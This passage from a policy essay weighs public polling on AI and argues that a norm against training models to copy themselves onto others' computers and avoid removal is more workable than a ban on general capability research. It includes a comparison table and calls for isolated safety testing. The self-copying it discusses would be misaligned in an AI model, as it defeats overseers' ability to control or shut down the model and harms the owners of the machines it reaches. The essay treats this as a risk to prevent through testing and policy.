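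Stigma can work without an agreement among companies, because employees, customers and investors can put pressure on each one separately. But a company that gives in alone bears the whole loss, and a competitor may do the work instead. A law that set the same limit for every company would spare them that loss without requiring them to make a deal.

### Public worry is not yet stigma

Many Americans would probably welcome a slowdown. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

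These polls measure what people think of AI and the speed of its development, not whether they think it is wrong to work on it. Someone can believe that AI is moving too fast and still be proud of a daughter who helps build it. To measure the stigma Miller described, a pollster would have to ask people whether they would be ashamed if their child joined an AI company, or would refuse to rent a flat to one of its researchers.

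There is better evidence of disapproval towards people who use AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to think less of them, and others did. But thinking that a colleague has taken a shortcut is very different from thinking that the engineer who built the tool is evil.

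Public worry could still restrain research through the law, because voters can support limits on what AI researchers' employers may build without despising the researchers themselves.

### A narrow capability and general research

Scientists could adopt a norm against training an AI model to copy itself onto other people's computers without permission and avoid removal. The conditions that helped restraint last in other sciences suggest that this norm would have a much better chance than one against making AI more capable in general.

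| Condition | Unauthorised self-copying | General capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | Mostly: criminals and spies might want it, but few ordinary customers would | No: customers pay billions |
| Available substitutes | Yes: engineers can install copies with the owner's permission | Partly: specialised models can do some of the same jobs |
| Costly or rare equipment | Not for adapting a capable model that anyone can download | Yes, at the frontier |
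| Visible violations | Only if the program spreads or its makers publish | Partly: large data centres are hard to hide, but better training methods are not |
| Agreement among experts | Probably wide | No |
| Law that follows the norm | Partly: computer crime laws in many countries forbid breaking into other people's machines | Few limits on capability itself |

A university or a large company would gain little from training such a model and would risk its reputation. Scientists could also state the rule in one sentence, so a researcher would know when she was about to break it. Criminals would ignore the norm, but they would get less help from skilled people and published methods.

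The norm would need an exception for safety testing, because the stigma could otherwise deter testers too. Testers have to find out whether a model can copy itself, and the realistic way to do that is to let it try on computers cut off from the internet.

A norm against general capability research would be much harder to define. The same improvement in reasoning might help a model design a medicine or attack a power station. Researchers would disagree about whether a cheaper training method or a model better at mathematics broke the rule. Those who thought the benefits outweighed the danger would see no reason to feel ashamed, and they could easily find employers who agreed.

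A norm against deliberately training models to copy themselves would not be enough, because general research could also produce this ability. A model that gets better at programming and finding security flaws will probably get better at copying itself, even if nobody trains it to. Anthropic's cryptography results came from an internal version of Claude, the general-purpose model it sells for everyday work such as writing and programming. Developers would therefore also have to test every powerful model for the ability to copy itself and hold back any that had it, even if customers were waiting to buy it.
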